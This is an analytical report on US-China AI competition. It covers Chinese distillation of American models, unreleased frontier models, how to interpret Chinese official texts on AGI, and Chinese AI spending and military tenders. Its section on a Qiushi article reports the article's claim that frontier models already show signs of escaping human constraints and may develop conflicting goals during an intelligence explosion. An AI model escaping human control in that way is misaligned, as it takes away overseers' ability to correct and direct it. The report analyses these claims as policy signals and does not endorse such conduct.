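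Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, credits talent, infrastructure and resources for much of Kimi K3's success, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The history of chip supply makes that plausible, since copied answers don't reduce the work of training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But both Neaher's view and the American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy are judgements rather than measurements.

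New safeguards at Anthropic may already be providing a better test. The company said in October that they had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, EconoTimes reports. If Claude's outputs were essential, the companies that used them most should improve more slowly in the first half of 2027. The wider gap in December's rankings fits that prediction, but it could also reflect a burst of American releases, and models released in the autumn may have been trained on data collected before the safeguards. Developers can also switch to other American models or buy old conversations from resellers.

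### What heavy copying would mean

If distillation contributes a great deal to Chinese models' performance, today's scores overstate what Chinese developers could do alone. Their reported costs would also be too low. The American agencies point out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation. Forecasts would change most, because progress that depends on distilling another developer's model could stall if access to that model ended.

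Any copied capability would still be real. A factory or a hacker can use a model that learned to program from Claude, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An assessment of the risk from existing Chinese models should therefore use their measured performance regardless of where it came from, but a forecast of China's capabilities in 2028 needs to take the source into account.

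The implication for export controls is less clear than Anthropic suggests. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, their rapid progress does not show that they can manage without American technology. But restricting chips would also do little to protect the American lead as long as copying is easy. Anthropic replies that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

### Tang Jie's argument about unreleased models

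In January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned against taking comfort from the success of Chinese open models. Tang said the gap "may in fact be widening" because the United States has many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Public tests cover nearly all of the Chinese companies' models but only some of the American companies' models.

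Tang had no inside knowledge of the American companies, but later events support part of the argument. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, according to the document Anthropic published with it. Even then, the general public could not use it. The first generally available model with a similar estimated score was Fable 5, which came out in June, about 15 weeks after the staff got Mythos. (scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been the same as the one Anthropic announced.)

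Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic will still use new models in its own research after a 14-day wait. Amodei also delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks, so the true frontier will also move a little more slowly.

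Withholding by itself does not make the true gap larger. Every developer has a model for some time before releasing it, and the lag depends on the difference between the two sides' delays:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Kimi K3 was released about five months after the American model it matched. If the American model had existed for six weeks before its release and Moonshot released K3 immediately, the true lag was about six and a half months. If Moonshot also waited six weeks, the true lag was still about five months.

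### How a shrinking gap can hide a growing one

In an invented example, a leader and a follower both improve steadily. The follower releases every model immediately. The leader does the same until January, then keeps its best models to itself and releases weaker ones.

| | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's best model | 150 | 162 | 174 |
| Leader's best public model | 150 | 154 | 158 |
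| Follower's best model | 142 | 149 | 156 |
| Public gap in points | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| True gap in points | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Public lag in months | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |
| True lag in months | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |

The public gap falls from 8 points to 2 over the year, while the true gap more than doubles. The public lag in months stays accurate for longer than the gap in points. It is still correct in July because the follower has only reached a level that the leader passed before it began withholding models. By the next January, the public lag is three months but the true lag is nine, because the leader had a model scoring 156 in April but did not release one until October.

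scaling01 thought in July that something like this explained Kimi K3's apparent success, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the law on releasing them was uncertain. Both companies have since released stronger models, and K3 has fallen well down the rankings. That is what scaling01's explanation predicts, but the same thing would have happened if the companies had finished those models only after July.

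### Whether Chinese developers hold models back

Chinese developers must have some unreleased models, since every model exists before it is released. For example, Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the data was for. That shows ordinary development, not a decision to keep a finished model secret.

Chinese companies have had less reason to delay releasing their models. Many win users by releasing models for free, and they have few spare chips to run a large model privately. DeepSeek's December policy and the limits on foreign access that Beijing has discussed may change that. A secret state programme is also possible, and it would not show up in test scores.

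On present evidence, American companies probably hold back more than Chinese ones, and Tang's argument is at least partly right. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Anthropic's six-week and 15-week figures come from a single model and no Chinese developer has published a comparable date.

### What disclosures would settle

The most useful step on distillation would be for Anthropic to publish the experiments it mentions. It could train copies of an open model on different numbers of Claude's answers and report how much each copy improved on private tests. Other researchers could repeat the work and use the results to estimate how much capability a model would gain from 151 million exchanges. Chinese developers could train a small model with and without American outputs and publish both scores. Neither experiment would require Anthropic to reveal how it catches distillers.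 An auditor trusted by both sides could examine the account records in private.

Each developer could report when its staff first used an unreleased model and how the model scored at that time. Anthropic has already given the date for Mythos Preview. A government could collect the same information in confidence and publish only the average delay, which would be enough to correct the public lag.

The release pause also makes it possible to test how much Chinese developers depend on copying without anyone's cooperation, because they cannot distil models they have no access to. If Anthropic's pause lasts and other American companies also hold back releases, developers who depend on copying should stop gaining on the best public models, while those who don't should overtake them.

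## How to read Chinese official documents on AI

Analysts who want to know what China's leaders intend for AI work largely from speeches, plans and articles that the Party and the government publish. The language is repetitive. This makes small changes easy to notice, and also makes it easy to read too much into a single word. Specialists ask five questions about a text:

- Who issued it, and how senior is that body?
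- Who is the intended audience: officials, the Chinese public or foreigners?
- Is the wording new?
- Do later articles in official media repeat and explain it?
- Do ministries and local governments act on it?

Documents from senior bodies are often less specific than those from junior officials. A Politburo statement may contain one vague sentence on AI, while a junior official's notice can specify how many chips a project must install.

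### Which texts carry the most authority

The order below is a working rule rather than an official one.

| Type of text | Example on AI | What it is good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readouts and Xi's speeches | Readout of April 2023 | Showing what the whole leadership has endorsed | Short, and seldom defines its terms |
| Five-year plans and State Council plans | 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Showing priorities that every ministry must follow | Long lists, in which one more item costs little |
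| Ministry notices and regulations | Calls for funding applications | Showing what officials think a phrase requires | May reflect one ministry's interests |
| Party newspapers and journals | *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* | Explaining official phrases and trying out new ones | Authority varies with the author |
| Scholars' essays | Articles by professors | Showing which ideas are in circulation | Commit nobody but the author |

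The author's position can raise a text's rank in the table. An article in *Qiushi* under Xi's name counts as much as a speech, and a minister's essay in a specialist magazine counts for more than a columnist's in a national newspaper.

Scholars' essays matter because officials borrow from them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites the view of Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, that a "world of ideas" helps inspire and frame policy. The new Five-Year Plan may be an example. Its drafters want general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance together, a pairing that Qian traces to a 2024 proposal by Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The plan also mentions swarm intelligence, which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua discussed in a 2025 speech on AGI. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because scientists also adopt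 vocabulary that officials like.

Analysts can easily find an essay to support almost any conclusion about China's AI ambitions. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, prefers practical "AI plus" applications to speculative breakthroughs towards AGI, and compares China's open-source approach to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Someone who cited only Di would think that China had no interest in AGI, while someone who cited only Zhu Songchun, the founder of Beijing's AGI institute, would think the opposite.

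### 通用人工智能 in three national texts

通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, combines 通用 ("general" or "all-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It can also describe any AI that handles many kinds of task, in contrast to specialised AI such as a face-recognition system. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft policy paper by Tsinghua University and Alibaba, uses both meanings in one sentence. It first describes language models as taking AI from specialised to general use, then calls this a leap towards 强人工智能（通用人工智能）, or "strong AI (AGI)". Strong AI usually means AI with human-level intelligence.

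The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed "data-driven mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论) among its topics for basic research. On the modest reading, this meant research into AI that could do more than one job, which Qian thinks analysts could safely assume at the time.

CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* supports a more ambitious reading of the 2017 plan. It examined work at some 30 organisations in three fields that the plan named: conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. It concluded that China saw this research as moving towards general AI. But it defined general AI as software that copes with new situations more independently, and said that it might not resemble human intelligence. That is a lower standard than matching people at nearly all cognitive work, so the two readings of the plan differ less than they first appear to. The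 modest reading fits the text better, because the plan's headline goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and general AI appeared only among the theory topics.

The Politburo met to discuss the economy on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The meeting's readout included the phrase 要重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of 通用人工智能", followed by calls for an innovation ecosystem and for guarding against risks. The preceding sentence in the readout was about electric vehicles and charging points.

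The two voices in ChinaTalk's staged debate disagree about what the leaders meant. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI before using the term. The Skeptic thinks the leaders had language models in mind, and cites a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later. The article referred to the meeting, distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, and placed the general-purpose kind in its "early stages".

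Chinese official media often publish articles like this to tell officials how to understand a new phrase, so the Skeptic's evidence is good but not conclusive. Many people define AGI by contrasting it with specialised AI, and someone who expected human-level AI later could well describe 2023's models as an early stage.

The bureaucracy's response supports the Skeptic's view more clearly. The industry ministry made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described included data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and officials who believed that the Politburo had ordered a push for human-level AI would presumably have asked for larger ones. Plans from Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong covered brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning, but their details emphasised healthcare, government services and self-driving cars.

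Even so, the ambitious meaning stayed in use. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the field was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term in a new context. In Qian's translation, the drafters encourage innovation in multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and in swarm intelligence, and want China to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. In the next sentence, they separately call for 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, to advance alongside models for particular industries. If 通用人工智能 meant only large models that can do many things, the drafters would be repeating themselves. Qian therefore no longer considers that narrower reading safe.

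A weaker version of the modest reading is still possible. The drafters may have been separating a research question from products that companies already sell. The term could then cover any AI more general than today's, even if it fell well short of human ability. The translator added the capital letters in "Artificial General Intelligence" in the English version, since Chinese has none.

Usage in the Party's main newspaper supports the ambitious reading. *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a January 2026 piece by the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei, contrasts people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with the way they talk about 超级人工智能, or superintelligence. The contrast makes most sense if both terms describe levels of intelligence. Official writers also have a separate term for AI far beyond human ability, which the plan's drafters did not use in this passage.

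Analysts can therefore learn more from the 2026 wording about what the term means than about how much the leaders want AGI. "Explore" is a mild verb, the passage sets no deadline, and Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. The 2026 text is longer and more carefully drafted than the 2023 one but calls only for exploration, which counts against reading "attach importance to" in 2023 as a call to race.

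### The Politburo's lecture on AI

The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert usually lectures and Xi then speaks. Its twentieth session, in April 2025, was about AI, and the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, one of the scientists interested in AGI.

State media publish Xi's remarks after these sessions but not the lecture, so outsiders can't tell whether Zheng discussed AGI. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, 张 quotes Xi's line, which later commentators repeated, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities (前所未有) and risks never encountered before (前所未遇). Xi's sentence is balanced and names no specific risk. 张 adds a list of risks that starts with algorithmic bias and misuse of data and ends with technology getting out of control (技术失控). Readers should not attribute these examples or their order to Xi.

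Qian treats Zheng's April 2025 briefing to the Politburo as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence among China's top leaders. In July, Zheng told China's main AI conference that an AI system should take a high-level goal, divide it into tasks, act, and use the results to improve its own behaviour, but that talk doesn't show what the Politburo heard in April.

### One speech and its interpreters

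On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on openness, safety, respect for different civilisations and global governance. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* translates the passage on risk, in which Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's team concluded that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the highest level of policy.

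Xi has more authority than any other speaker in China, but the phrase about human control was not new. China had already used it in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it proposed to other governments in October 2023. The audience in Shanghai was also partly foreign, and Xi was promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in the city. A reader who knew only the speech could reasonably wonder whether the warning was meant mainly for foreign audiences.

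The follow-up articles help to answer that, because many of them were for Chinese readers. They also interpret the speech very differently. Xinhua's commentary that day, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步*, closely follows Xi's passage on risk but replaces the closing words about human control with 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), a broader stock phrase. It also poses four questions, including how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. A week later, the overseas edition of *People's Daily* used that question as a headline, *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, and printed it with an essay on students who let AI do their homework and may lose the ability to think for themselves.

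Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* on 13 September. It listed six main risks, among them a threat to the security of China's political system, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) points out that the essay reuses phrases from Xi's July speech, and concludes that the Party worries most about losing its control of politics.

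So much repetition makes it fairly certain that controlling the risks of AI is official domestic policy as well as a message to foreigners. But officials can support that policy because they worry about students cheating, hostile propaganda or AI systems that escape human control. The phrase "under human control" is therefore not proof that China's leaders fear rogue AI, since they may have the other risks in mind.

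### Qiushi's warning about human survival

The most alarming official text so far is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the challenges of governing AI globally. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's journal of theory, published it in its 22nd issue of 2026 and posted it online on 16 November. One paragraph lists dangers that cross borders, including deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that act without human orders. The article then describes dangers it calls "even more alarming". It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that there could even be major risks that threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

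In this warning, the author states as fact that there are already signs of escape (已有…迹象), but says only that AI "may" (有可能) develop such goals and "might even" (甚至可能) endanger humanity.

In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for the runaway progress that recursive self-improvement might produce. The more literal Chinese equivalent is 智能爆炸, but the author wrote 爆发, which can mean an eruption, an outbreak or a burst of growth. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers prefer the looser translation "intelligence burst". This looser sense is common. The Tsinghua and Alibaba draft, for example, uses 爆发式发展 for the boom in generative AI, without suggesting that the AI is improving itself.

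However, the context favours the technical sense. Earlier in the article, the author says that advanced agents already show signs of continuing self-evolution, and that traditional methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities. The warning then describes AI developing its own goals during the 爆发, which would be an odd description of a sales boom. "Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation, but a careful writer would print the Chinese beside it. The reference to a threat to human survival (威胁人类生存) is unambiguous under either translation.

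**The author.** The article is signed 青原 (Qing Yuan) and gives no post or institution. The name looks like a pen name. Party publications often use pen names for articles by their own staff or by writing groups. The editors of a senior Party journal must have approved the text, but nothing in it identifies a minister or a member of the Politburo as the source. The article quotes Xi by name in several places, but the sentence about survival is not in quotation marks or attributed to him.

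The idea had circulated in China for months. 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported that Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University, told a Beijing forum in July that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed. In the same month, Xinhua's survey *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* attributed a warning about AI turning on people to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer. In September a *Global Times* report, translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), attributed "doomsday" warnings to three researchers at Anthropic. The new development was that *Qiushi* was willing to print the warning without attributing it to a scholar or a foreigner.

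Sheehan, who has followed the subject for years, considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Sheehan (2024) found that AI safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology. Some readers answer that the article may express only the journal's own view and doesn't amount to a change of policy. Both views can be correct, since Sheehan is judging the strength of the language and the seniority of the outlet, not what the government has decided.

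The author's recommendations are much milder than the warning. The author asks for safety "red lines" and repeats Xi's July passage on risk almost word for word, including the part about human control. But in the same paragraph, the author asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to make full use of AI in the economy. The author never proposes slowing down. For international cooperation, the author suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This starting point suggests that the author doesn't think human survival is at stake within a few years.

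**Timing and audience.** *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal read mainly by Party officials, which suggests the article had a domestic purpose. It may also have had a diplomatic one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the article went online, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

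The warning also supports the article's main argument. Its paragraph ends by saying that no country can manage these dangers alone, and a later one blames "certain countries" for export controls and for small clubs that bypass the United Nations. An author making that case would have reason to mention a danger to all humanity, whether or not China's leaders were worried about it. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" in September, only two months earlier. Either opinion had shifted by November, or *Qiushi* and those officials disagreed.

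On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website posted *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, which repeats the warning word for word. The article is an extract from the original, prepared by the website's own column, so it is not independent confirmation. Within 25 seconds the column had posted two more extracts, *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* on the weaknesses of existing governance and *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* on remedies. All three link to the original. Foreign analysts had drawn attention to the warning over the previous eleven days, but the editors kept it when they shortened the introduction for the extract. This shows that nobody had ordered the journal to drop the sentence.

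Independent use of the same words, in a *People's Daily* commentary or a Politburo member's speech, would have been more informative. Three weeks after publication, it is too early to judge whether ministries will act. The clearest sign would be a rule that cites risks to human survival and requires developers to test models for self-improvement or attempts to escape control. The article is good evidence that a Party journal can discuss extinction risk in its own name, but weak evidence that the Politburo has changed its mind.

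### How official texts mislead

Officials sometimes choose words to please a foreign government. Stan reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), it said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term. If the term appears in a joint statement, an analyst should treat it as a courtesy until it also appears in instructions to Chinese ministries. Officials can also play down an ambition to avoid alarming Washington. The Believer argues that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang did this when he said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition".

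Official texts also lag behind events. The Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 only after ChatGPT made it a common topic. *Qiushi* wrote about self-evolving agents two months after Z.ai announced a small version of recursive self-improvement. An analyst who waited for an official phrase would have learned about both developments late.

Selective quotation is the hardest problem to notice, because each quotation can be accurate. From the same *Qiushi* article, one writer could report that the Party fears extinction, another that it wants more room for industry, and a third that it blames the United States for blocking cooperation. Someone who read only the third extract of 27 November would think the article never mentioned survival. It helps to report the strongest sentence with the author's recommendations, and to say how much of the text is about something else.

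### Wording that would signal an AGI drive

A change of verb in a senior text would be stronger evidence of China's ambitions than any number of new essays. If a Politburo readout or a State Council plan replaced "explore" with 实现 ("achieve") and gave a date, it would turn a research interest into a commitment. A definition that ruled out the more modest reading of the term would do the same.

Another signal would be the language of national mobilisation. Xi has praised the approach of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. In early 2025, however, ChinaTalk found no sign that he had applied that approach to AGI. If a text named 通用人工智能 as a task for the 举国体制, the "whole-nation system" for concentrating people and money on one goal, it would be hard to interpret as support for useful applications.

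The best evidence would be the same instruction at several levels: a Politburo sentence, then a *People's Daily* article explaining that it meant human-level AI, then ministry notices assigning the job and the chips to particular laboratories. In 2023, the Politburo sentence was ambiguous, the *People's Daily* explanation pointed towards general-purpose AI, and the ministry notices called for data centres of about a thousand chips.

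More frequent use of a fashionable term would be much weaker evidence. The absence of strong wording is also weaker evidence than its presence would be. China developed its atomic bomb in secret, and a small AGI project could also go unannounced. But a programme that needed help from many provinces, companies and power suppliers would be harder to run without written instructions, some of which would probably become public.

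## What spending, regulation and military purchasing reveal

Analysts usually give more weight to actions that require sacrifice than to words, because people who only want to impress an audience tend to choose the gesture that makes them give up less. An official can write that China should "explore" AGI without giving up anything, but a government that pays for a data centre has less money for hospitals and submarines.

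Costly actions can still mislead. Banks and companies announce large spending totals that may include existing business or never be spent in full. The same purchase can also serve different aims. One company might buy 50,000 chips to train what it hopes will become AGI, while another buys 50,000 to rent to online shops. Both would pay the same supplier and put up the same kind of building. Outsiders would need to know what the chips are used for to tell the two apart, and companies rarely publish that.

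### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The Believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate points out that every major ministry attended the launch, and that the bank's chairman gave priority to computing centres in eight national hubs. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid speculative research.

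Bank of China's figures support the Skeptic. According to its *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, the bank's outstanding credit to core AI companies exceeded 400 billion yuan at the end of June, probably in 2025. Equity, bonds, insurance and leasing together came to about 82 billion. Borrowers have to repay loans, so a bank will usually prefer lending to a factory with customers over a laboratory doing speculative research on intelligence. Outstanding credit can also include loans made before the bank announced the plan.

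AI is evidently one of several industries that China's big state banks favour. In May 2026 Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan to biomedicine over five years, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). The Standard's *Chinese banks boost loans to tech sector* reports that an official at another big state bank told Reuters its lending priorities for 2026 included AI, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology.

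### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba publishes its capital spending every quarter, so outsiders can check its progress. The figures below come from KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill*, except those for the last quarter, which come from Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026).

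| Quarter ending | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 99.2 |
| March 2026 | 26.9 | 126.1 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 193.8 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 244.3 |

Halfway through its three-year spending plan, Alibaba had spent 64% of the planned total. That spending covers the whole company, so the amount that went to AI and cloud computing is smaller. Computing power has also grown more slowly than spending. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributed part of the latest increase in spending to more expensive chip components.

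Alibaba has signalled that its investment could rise above or fall below its plans. In May 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would exceed its three-year spending target of 380 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns* gives the period as the next five years, which would make this a weaker promise than exceeding the target within three. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Wu then said that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, along with its capital spending, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He still expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and early 2028.

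Wu calls AGI a certainty, but he defends the spending to investors on ordinary commercial grounds. The Stack's *Alibaba's profit takes a hit as data centre bill spikes* reports that he expects the spending to pay for itself within two and a half to three years. A bet on AGI is more likely to show up in the division that contains Alibaba's model laboratory and its Qwen apps. 饶 reports that this division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about three times its loss a year earlier. Even that loss is ambiguous evidence of such a bet, because it includes the cost of answering the apps' users.

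Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the same quarter, more than six times as much as a year before. Ganglani quotes its strategy chief, James Mitchell, as saying that Tencent's cloud business mostly runs finished models for customers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that the American restrictions would delay training of the company's next model. Tencent is therefore both running and training models, but its accounts don't show how much it spends on each.

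American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while five Chinese cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America had forecast up to $98 billion for China that year. For 2026, Bloomberg expected the American total to exceed $400 billion and the Chinese total to stay flat. The forecast for China now looks much too low, because Alibaba's spending in the first three quarters and Tencent's in the third alone add up to about $34 billion. At their third-quarter rate, the two companies would spend nearly $80 billion a year, about a fifth of the American forecast, which also dates from early in the year.

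### Chip funds and private investors

China's national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, raised $47 billion for its third round. The four American companies would spend that much in about six weeks at the rate Bloomberg expected for 2026. China needs chips for cars, phones and missiles whether or not it wants AGI, so the fund is consistent with every view of its leaders' intent. An earlier state "megaproject" devoted to AI is more informative. According to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate, it received only $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects.

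Stanford's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, or 23 times China's, according to Caixin Global's digest. That implies about $12 billion for China. Alibaba's capital spending alone was roughly $14 billion in the last three quarters of that year, so the Chinese figure must leave out what established companies spend on their own data centres. The figure will also soon look out of date, because DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in a single round in 2026. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023, according to the same digest, an average of less than $8 billion a year.

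| Money | American comparison | View of intent it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, $28 billion a year | 7% of four companies' expected spending in 2026 | Adoption, with AI as one industry among several |
| Alibaba, $7.5 billion in a quarter | Average of $25 billion a quarter for each of the four | Commerce, with some exploration of AGI |
| Big Fund, $47 billion in all | About six weeks of the four companies' spending | All of them |
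| Private investment, $12 billion in 2025 | $286 billion | Adoption, or AGI without enough willing investors |

None of this looks like a crash programme, but part of the difference reflects limits on what China can buy. DeepSeek's founder thought the company would struggle to spend even 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026. In Luong's comparison of the largest training runs of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The shortage of chips may also help explain that gap.

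### What AI Plus counts

In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set the main targets of AI Plus, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. The targets for new-generation smart devices and AI agents are a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030.

VandeHei describes the target as AI in 90% of the economy, which is looser than the State Council's text. The State Council's examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers, home appliances and wearables, and the United States Studies Centre found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. If every phone with a built-in assistant counts, people could bring China close to the target by replacing their old phones, even if they never use the assistant.

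The order of the document supports the view that leaders mainly want adoption. It first covers six fields in which AI is to be used, from science and industry to public administration. The clause on models comes seventh and calls for research along several paths and new model architectures. A later clause calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Johnson, who thinks Beijing wants both AGI and adoption, could fairly cite these two clauses as support. The funding clause promises more public money and "patient capital" but gives no amount.

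In January 2026, eight departments acted on the adoption half by issuing a plan for AI in manufacturing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026). The plan also aims to secure the supply of core AI technologies by 2027, which the leaders would want under any of the three views.

Public figures on results mostly count people who use chatbots and similar tools. China had about 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). By December 2025 there were 602 million, or 42.8% of the population, Huanqiu reports. Three-quarters of the year's growth came in the months after DeepSeek's R1 made headlines and before the State Council issued its targets in August, so it can't be attributed to the programme. China Daily adds that 80.9%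 of users were asking the tools questions, which is very different from using them to run a factory.

Estimates of the industry's size don't measure adoption well either. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a research institute under the industry ministry, which put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40%, with applications making up 55%. That growth rate implies about 860 billion yuan for 2024, but China Daily had reported just over 700 billion. The two estimates probably rest on different definitions of the industry. Neither shows whether AI helps hospitals or factories work better, which is the aim of an adoption programme. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, calls the AI Plus targets "lofty".

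### Control and speed in regulation

Baidu's long wait for a chatbot licence in 2023 is weak evidence about China's pursuit of AGI, though the Skeptic takes it as a sign that Beijing puts control ahead of speed. The licence was for public release, so Baidu could keep training its models while it waited. A government could censor every chatbot and still be racing to AGI in its laboratories. The process has also become routine, with the number of registered services rising from 346 in March 2025 (China Daily) to 538 in August (TechNode, 2025), or nearly 40 a month.

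China's restriction on imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 is better evidence. Leaders who wanted AGI as soon as possible would presumably have taken every useful chip. China's leaders turned away one that runs models well, which gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. This suggests that self-reliance mattered more to them than speed. They may still want AGI, because a government that expects a long contest might make the same choice. The sacrifice was also limited, since the H20 is weak at training.

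The travel approvals and proposed export controls of 2026 show that officials consider AI specialists and technology valuable enough to keep in China. Officials would have reason to impose such restrictions whether they wanted AGI or wanted to protect a profitable industry.

### What the military asks for

The largest public study of Chinese military purchasing, *China's Military AI Wish List*, covers more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from January 2023 to December 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) selected the tenders from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model. They also used a language model to translate the tenders, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

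Many of the tenders ask for software that helps officers decide. One unit wanted to predict the course of political events from news and other public sources. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other units asked for:

- ways to find American ships and submarines
- tools for detecting and jamming satellite signals
- systems that make deepfakes, and others that detect them
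- face and gait recognition
- automatic defences against intruders on military networks.

Most of the tenders had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the military is experimenting widely and expects little from any single project. They found no tenders for major weapons systems. Some units asked for DeepSeek's models, so the military is at least partly adapting commercial AI to its needs.

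The total of 9,000 covers a broad range of technology, including data-management systems, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, and the researchers chose to include doubtful cases in cyber security. An earlier study by CSET, published in October 2021, covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020. The difference between the two totals does not measure growth, because the earlier study counted contracts that the military and state defence companies had awarded, while the newer one counted requests. Readers also cannot easily check the newer study, since the tenders are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

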